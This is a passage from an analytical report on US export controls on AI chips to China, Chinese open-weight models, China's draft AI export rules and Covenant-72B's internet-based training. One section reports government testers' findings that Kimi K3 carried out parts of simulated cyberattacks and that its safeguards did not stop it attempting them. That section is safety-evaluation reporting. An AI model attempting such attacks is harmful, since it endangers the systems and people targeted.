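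The exporter has to show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers. It can ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

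The table shows how far the policy has swung. The TPP figures are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Sales to customers in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Unrestricted until 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Unrestricted until April 2025, possible again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |
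| B200 | almost 40,000 | BIS presumes refusal |

In 2026 the US government was licensing exports of a chip with more than six times the arithmetic speed of one it had blocked in 2025.

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on these licences. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes that both companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed firms.

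If all these chips had arrived, they would have added almost twice as much computing power as China had previously bought legally from foreign companies. Hardly any seem to have arrived. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and the released records still listed the approved orders as not shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The figures are better evidence of how many chips Chinese companies want, and how many Washington was willing to let them buy, than of how many they have.

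### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether that included renting out time on a chip. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

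By November 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. This was about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Most of the known capacity is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

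At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They could train the smaller example model, which takes 10^24 FLOP, in about 38 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The limit is far below what frontier training requires, and it will affect companies that rent chips to serve a popular model. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send more than twice as much without a licence.

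The rule has several provisions against evasion. A developer can't avoid the limit by dividing a job among connected data centres, because BIS adds up their capacity. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs a licence before it starts renting chips it already owns to Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

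The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on what it shipped and to whom. Exports to the United Arab Emirates are treated separately and need a licence unless everyone involved is on a list of approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

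The new rule also places duties on chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which may not know who will eventually use the chips they make. BIS had already told manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is in China, another controlled country or one of the five newly listed ones. For chips in the strictest category, manufacturers and packaging companies now need a licence wherever the chips are going, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorised".

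These duties also affect chips that have little to do with AI training. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung paused shipments to phone makers such as Xiaomi. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised either, so their orders face disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

It is too early to know how well the rule will work, but it has some gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The rule also exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend products or content. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance both recommends videos and trains AI models, so BIS would have to find out which of these a given set of chips was used for.

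The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress didn't pass the bill, and BIS issued the rule anyway. BIS also says some of these rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule, for instance where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

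ChinaTalk's modelling estimates the rule's effect by the end of 2028. For every tenth of the rented capacity that the rule stops, China would reach a given level of frontier compute a little more than a month later, so stopping half would cause a delay of five or six months. The estimate covers only compute, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in AI capabilities to be narrower. It also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

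### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made two estimates, one from chips that disappeared outside China and one from sales inside it.

The estimate of diverted chips started with the cases in indictments and news reports, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. This total was reduced because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased to account for undiscovered smuggling. The increase was based on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

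The estimate of resold chips started with the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, the ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Adding an allowance for buyers who had not gone through dealers brought the estimate to about 700,000. The final figure combines the two results and gives more weight to the cases of diversion.

Epoch AI's detection rate is mostly guesswork, based partly on how often the authorities discover tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether they detect chip smuggling at a similar rate. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the diverted chips on record. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company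 in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI wrote.

ChinaTalk estimated a lower total of 452,000. Its median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's ranges overlap a great deal, but this is weak confirmation because both relied on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

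Tighter controls also make smuggling more profitable. During the three months of the H20 ban, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so Chinese authorities don't help the United States stop the trade.

American enforcement has been uneven. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department hadn't added a Chinese company to one of its export control lists since October. This was the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Licence applications also take much longer than they did a few years ago, possibly because BIS has too few staff or its officials are in no hurry. BIS expects the November rule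 to bring about a hundred more applications a year, and someone will also have to check what data centre operators in Malaysia and elsewhere say about their customers. Supporters of building location checks into chips hope the checks will make some of this work easier.

### Chipmaking tools, memory and Huawei

The United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, because restricting finished chips would achieve little if China could make enough good ones itself. In December 2024 it extended these controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist.

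Much of this equipment comes from other countries. The United States claims authority over it through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods made abroad with American technology. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the 2024 version can apply to a foreign machine that contains a single American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every chipmaking machine contains one. The restriction covers all of China for some advanced machines, but for almost all the others it covers only certain factories that BIS has linked to advanced chips.

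Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. In testimony to a Senate committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. The same estimate put American production at 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as much. If a B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, as the similar B200 is, Huawei's output would equal 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

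ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Huawei was already producing chips at roughly this rate. ChinaTalk estimated that China had acquired about 1.25 million Huawei chips since the start of 2024, equivalent to 700,000 H100s. These comparisons use the chips' advertised speeds, and it isn't clear how close the chips come to those speeds in practice.

In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) blamed Huawei's low output on the controls. Huawei struggles to get enough memory, and SMIC, which makes its processors, lacks the tools to expand quickly and has to ration its capacity. The committee was arguing against H200 sales, so it had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness.

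White House officials had reportedly come to view Huawei more favourably before they approved those sales. They found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, though it uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72. Huawei can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as cluster builders did in the 1990s. But those builders could buy as many processors as they liked, whereas Huawei's chips are scarce and each large system needs hundreds of them.

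### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up China's sources of compute in April 2026. All figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
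| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time, so China had access to roughly one seventh. A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and got almost the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. China's total has probably grown a lot since. If the 1.2 million H100-equivalents rented in November were a fifth of China's compute, the total that month was around 6 million, though ChinaTalk had also changed its model by then, which may explain part of the increase.

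Just over half of the April total came from smuggling and renting. Chinese companies still had a good deal of access to the best chips, even though the controls formally barred those chips from China. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, suggests that several leading Chinese models show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and which Chinese companies can only get by renting or smuggling.

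The controls still seem to have caused a shortage. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is a major constraint, according to Feith. They might exaggerate, for example to excuse a weak product, but licence applications also suggest a shortage. In six months, companies applied for licences to sell China 3.4 million chips, each at least about as fast as an H100. Together, these chips would provide more compute than ChinaTalk estimated China had in total. Some buyers probably asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut their orders. But ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, and BIS returned the applications without a decision.

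### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips, much as earlier restrictions encouraged India to build its Param computers. Huawei's recent growth fits this argument. Most of China's domestic compute comes from Huawei chips that went into production in 2024, after the controls began, and Chinese developers who would have preferred to buy from Nvidia bought from Huawei instead.

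The Congressional Research Service notes that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the controls began. Easier access to American chips doesn't seem to have changed that goal. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted them. So the controls can't be the only reason China invests in chips, and lifting them might not slow that investment much.

More demand doesn't produce more chips right away. If SMIC is already rationing its capacity, another customer for Huawei mostly means a longer wait for chips. Over several years, the extra revenue could pay for research and new factories, and Chinese firms could learn to make the tools and memory they can't import. The chip controls probably do strengthen China's chipmakers in the long run, while the controls on tools and memory hold them back for now, though nobody knows how long that will last. The case for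 restricting finished chips is therefore much weaker if the restrictions on tools and memory fail.

### Enough chips for one large run

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is about twenty times that, and its low estimate is nine times that. The low and high estimates differ by about forty times the number of chips needed, so a government trying to prevent a run of this size couldn't tell from such estimates whether it had succeeded.

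Someone would still have to collect the chips, and many sellers in China handle only dozens or hundreds at a time. Nvidia also won't repair smuggled chips. But the Supermicro case alone involved an estimated 80,000 chips, about half of them of a newer and faster type than the H100. A company with government support could also use Chinese chips or combine several sources. The controls would therefore not reliably prevent someone from training one such model, even if it were very dangerous.

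Supplying a whole industry through smuggling is much harder. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents provided about as much computing power as one American developer, xAI, had at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies had to share them. The companies needed chips for experiments, which take far more computing than final training runs, and for answering customers' requests. A control that lets through enough chips for twenty large training runs can still leave most developers without enough.

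The largest training runs also keep growing. If their growth since Grok 4 has followed Epoch AI's trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That would require about 1.8 million H100s running for 90 days, almost three times the median estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

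## Chinese open-weight models built under the chip controls

In 2023, the year after the first chip controls, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a licence for building AI models could not work. They reasoned that a developer with bad intentions won't apply for a licence, so the government has to look for unlicensed training runs, most likely by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of building a model with any given ability, and the know-how is public, so the government would have to watch smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a licence for only the largest models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most,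 buy a few years of time".

Their first piece of evidence is that the computing needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Their second is Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, which took 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips 60 days to train. They put its cost at under $1 million, though the cloud prices they quote give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Falcon was much less capable than GPT-4, so it showed that a useful model was cheap to train, but not that a frontier model was.

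They also thought requiring a licence would do harm, because if only a few companies were allowed to build the best models, thousands of apps would share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's screening software might be rejected everywhere.

The United States never introduced such a licence, so the argument has not been tested directly. But the chip controls made computing power scarce in China, which gave Chinese developers a strong reason to find out how little of it they needed.

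### What the Chinese developers built

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. All four Chinese models in the table are open-weight.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 122.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 122.9 |
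| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 132.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 135.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 134.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 145.8 |

The updated R1 scored six points below Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI puts the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at seven points, so the gap was not enormous.

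At the chip speed and the lower rental price assumed earlier, the final run for each of these Chinese models would cost between $5 million and $8 million. DeepSeek's own figure for V3 was about $5.6 million. That figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's shares fell almost 20%, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

The $5.6 million figure is plausible as the cost of renting chips for the final training run, but it excludes staff, data, earlier experiments and failed runs. If final runs made up the same small share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the two Chinese developers in Denain and Wu's comparison, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. That is still cheap by American standards, but more than a university department could afford.

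Training runs have grown since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 6,400 H100s for 90 days and cost $33 million to $47 million in rent. Smugglers alone had brought about a hundred times that many chips into China by the end of 2025, so the controls can hardly be what stops Chinese companies from doing one larger run.

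Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. By early December, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba has also passed 2 trillion parameters with its Qwen3.8 models. The company plans models of 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

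### Why the same ability needs less compute each year

Better design is part of the explanation. Kimi K3 consists of 896 "expert" networks and uses only 16 of them at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are therefore active for any one token, and training it takes about a 27th of the arithmetic per token that it would if every parameter were active. The real saving is smaller, because such a model isn't as good as one of the same size that uses all its parameters. K2, released a year earlier, already had a design of this kind, but Moonshot says that two further changes to how information passes through the model made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient.

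Other comparisons give different yearly rates. Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4's score 15 months later with a tenth of the compute, an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. But comparing just two models can be misleading. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 got the same score as the month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) with a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Claude used. Algorithms can't have improved tenfold in a month, but some developers are more efficient than others, and outsiders' compute estimates for closed models are rough.

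*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites much larger falls, of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but these are falls in the price of running a model of a given ability, which has dropped faster than the cost of training one.

A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for training seems a reasonable middle estimate. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. A developer who needs 3,200 H100s for 90 days today would need about 360 for the same period in two years, and the rent would fall from $16 million to under $2 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The same reduction would take more than four years if the compute needed fell 1.7-fold a year, and about 15 months if it fell sixfold a year.

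Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the trend. If a law set its licence threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP on about 320 chips a little over four years later. To keep covering models of that ability, the government would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year, and each cut would require more developers to get a licence.

### Distillation

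A developer can also save compute by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions over the network, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce the good ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Distillation takes little compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that taught that model to solve the problems. Training a model with as many active parameters as K3 on a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would add about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

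Distillation probably explains some of the Chinese developers' progress, but people disagree about how much. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi thinks Moonshot clearly trained K3 partly on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects that restricting distillation would not decide who is ahead.

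Distillation also has limits. A student model can learn only from what the teacher model will answer, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of training may explain why K3 is relatively weak at cyberattacks. A developer who relied on distillation alone would always be behind, because someone else has to build the stronger model first and let outsiders use it.

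### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about four months to about ten. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average since January at four months, slightly more than in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete.

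The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the model, released in June, performed like one OpenAI had released the previous December.

The spread comes mainly from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or by letting its questions into the training data, but they can't easily do so for a private one. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public set of mathematics problems where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private programming test, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across a wider range of benchmarks, open models are roughly four to six months behind on public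 tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The longer figure is probably the better estimate of the gap on unfamiliar work.

Estimates of the lag also depend on how it is measured. Interconnects points out that Epoch AI and CAISI both test coding with very simple tools, although developers train their models to work with much better ones. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds that an open model's performance usually falls between that of two closed models, so the estimated lag depends on which one is used for comparison.

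It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. The average gap measured by Epoch AI has grown by a month. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models took about 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and only five to six months to match the first good agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although K3 may score higher on their tests.

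All these figures start from a model's release date. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so the first developer can be alone in having an ability for several months longer than the figures indicate. Even so, the "few years" that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed now looks too long. A licence might have worked better than the chip controls, which leave Chinese companies free to train whatever they can, but it would have needed China's agreement.

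### What testers found about dangerous abilities

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open models performed as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the closed models.

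AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network that nobody was defending. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a harder test involving 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so with about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

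Later open models are more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence about the model's safeguards than about its ability to help someone make a weapon.

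Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard for K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3, released about three months earlier, had scored 33%, so the new model's other improvements easily outweighed the effect of the removal. A gap in a model's knowledge is still probably harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because somebody has to supply the missing material.

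### Keeping a lead without preventing an ability

Supporters of the chip controls reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute. If a new method lets a Chinese developer reach last year's frontier with a third of the chips, an American company can use the same method on all of its chips and advance the frontier. The controls then keep American companies ahead, even though they fail to keep a given ability scarce.

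That lead can be estimated from the growth in compute and the improvement in algorithms. On Epoch AI's trend, the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in compute. A developer with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about ten months behind. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, the ratio of the largest Chinese runs to Grok 4, it would be about 14 months behind.

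The measured lag is mostly shorter than that, and Lambert finds it surprising that the closed models haven't pulled further ahead. Distillation and practising for benchmarks could both partly explain why they haven't. Lambert still expects the American companies to pull further ahead, partly because they learn from customers' daily use of their products and partly because Chinese developers may run short of money. If that is right, the controls give American companies a lead of between several months and a little over a year.

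### The machine needed to run a downloaded model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot stores most of them at about four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 20 H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have much more memory, and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more chips.

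At $2.35 an hour each, 20 H100s cost about $410,000 a year and 64 cost $1.3 million. Hobbyists and many small firms can't afford that, but a criminal group could rent 64 chips for a week at the on-demand price for about $36,000. A cloud company that checked its customers might notice, but an order of that size is ordinary.

People with less hardware have to use weaker models. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The need for expensive hardware therefore adds months to the time an ability takes to spread, and limits how many people can use it in the meantime.

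### Withheld weights and China's draft export controls

The supply of strong open models depends on a handful of Chinese companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba still publishes many of its models but now withholds some. Understanding AI noted in December 2025 that the company had kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published weights for major models this year.

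Lambert argues that an American ban on large open models would fail because another country would train and publish one. China's government is better placed to stop publication. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, separate from its existing filing rules for chatbots. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the draft would ban the export of 6 of these technologies, including AI for writing malicious code, and require a licence for the other 17.

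A large model's weights, source code and training methods would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model released by 20 October would meet the compute threshold. ChinaTalk counts four that meet the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

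The exemptions are broad. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers, or letting foreigners use a model over the network. A company that wants to publish the weights of a new model above the limits would get an automatic licence. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that such exports could go ahead once the company registers them.

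These exemptions are still proposals, but a temporary rule already requires registration before selling any of the listed technologies abroad, licensing them for use there, or transferring control of them to a foreign owner. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form may also be meant to cover open releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the rule took effect, so the rule has not stopped open releases.

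If the draft becomes law, China will have a form of release control in which officials approve nearly every model but could start refusing. Until then, ChinaTalk notes, companies have a reason to publish their largest models quickly, because models that are already public will be exempt.

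## Covenant-72B: a model trained over the internet

Chinese developers used fewer chips than their American rivals, but they still trained each model on large clusters. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI published a language model trained on chips belonging to dozens of separate participants, who exchanged their work over the internet. Anyone with the right hardware could join without permission. If frontier models could be trained this way, a government could no longer count on finding them by looking for very large data centres.

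### Why chips usually sit side by side

Developers speed up training by running many copies of a model at once and giving each copy different text. At each step, the copies compute slightly different changes to the weights. The chips have to average these changes before the next step, or the copies will diverge. For a large model, this requires moving terabytes of data hundreds of thousands of times, which is why data centres connect their chips with special high-speed links.

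Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. Sharing one update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Training needs roughly 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

The usual solution is to share updates less often. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues found that participants could take up to 500 training steps alone before averaging their updates, with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

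### How the run worked

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent the others a compressed summary of how its weights had changed. For every block of 4,096 weights, the summary included only the 64 largest changes. Each change took 14 bits, with 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to later summaries. Since they also shared only once every 30 steps, total traffic was over 4,000 times lower than if they had sent full updates at every step.

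Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At most 20 participants could contribute to a round, so a full round used about 160 chips, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs used, so almost a third of the submissions went unused. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. A program called a validator checked whether each update improved the model, and penalised participants who seemed to be copying others.

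Sharing took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, the figure was 82%. These percentages reflect only how long the chips spent waiting, not how fast they ran. The amount of text processed per round implies that each B200 ran at about 20% of its peak speed, while chips in a good data centre reach about 40%.

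The participants probably didn't have ordinary home connections either. Each summary was about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download up to 20 of them. The paper gives a download limit of 500 megabits per second. At that speed, the downloads alone would take more than ten minutes. The timings make more sense if the limit was 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast.

### A 2023-class model

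Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25 and one two-hundredth of 10^26. Training DeepSeek-V3 took seven times as much compute.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres. K2-65B comes from the LLM360 project and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. LLaMA-2-70B is a Meta model from 2023. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

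| | Covenant-72B | K2-65B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

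So training over the internet did not ruin the model. How much it lowered the model's quality is harder to say, because the three models had different training data. Covenant-72B scored only 62.5 on MMLU, below both of the others, until a last phase on higher-quality text, using just over 1% of the tokens, raised its score to 67.1. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but finds it a bit old-fashioned now.

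Training Covenant-72B wasn't especially cheap. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour. The run lasted about 6,200 rounds, or three months of training, so renting the chips behind the accepted updates would cost around $1.8 million. At the data-centre prices used earlier, the same money would pay for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, twice as large as Covenant's. The hourly price looks plausible, although Cruz works on a competing system and has a reason to stress Covenant's costs.

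### Splitting the model into pieces

In Covenant's method, every participant has to hold the whole model, so each needs eight expensive chips. Cruz calls this permissionless in theory but says "almost no one can join". The alternative is to give each participant a few layers of the model and pass the intermediate results from one to the next. Each participant then needs only one chip, but they have to communicate constantly.

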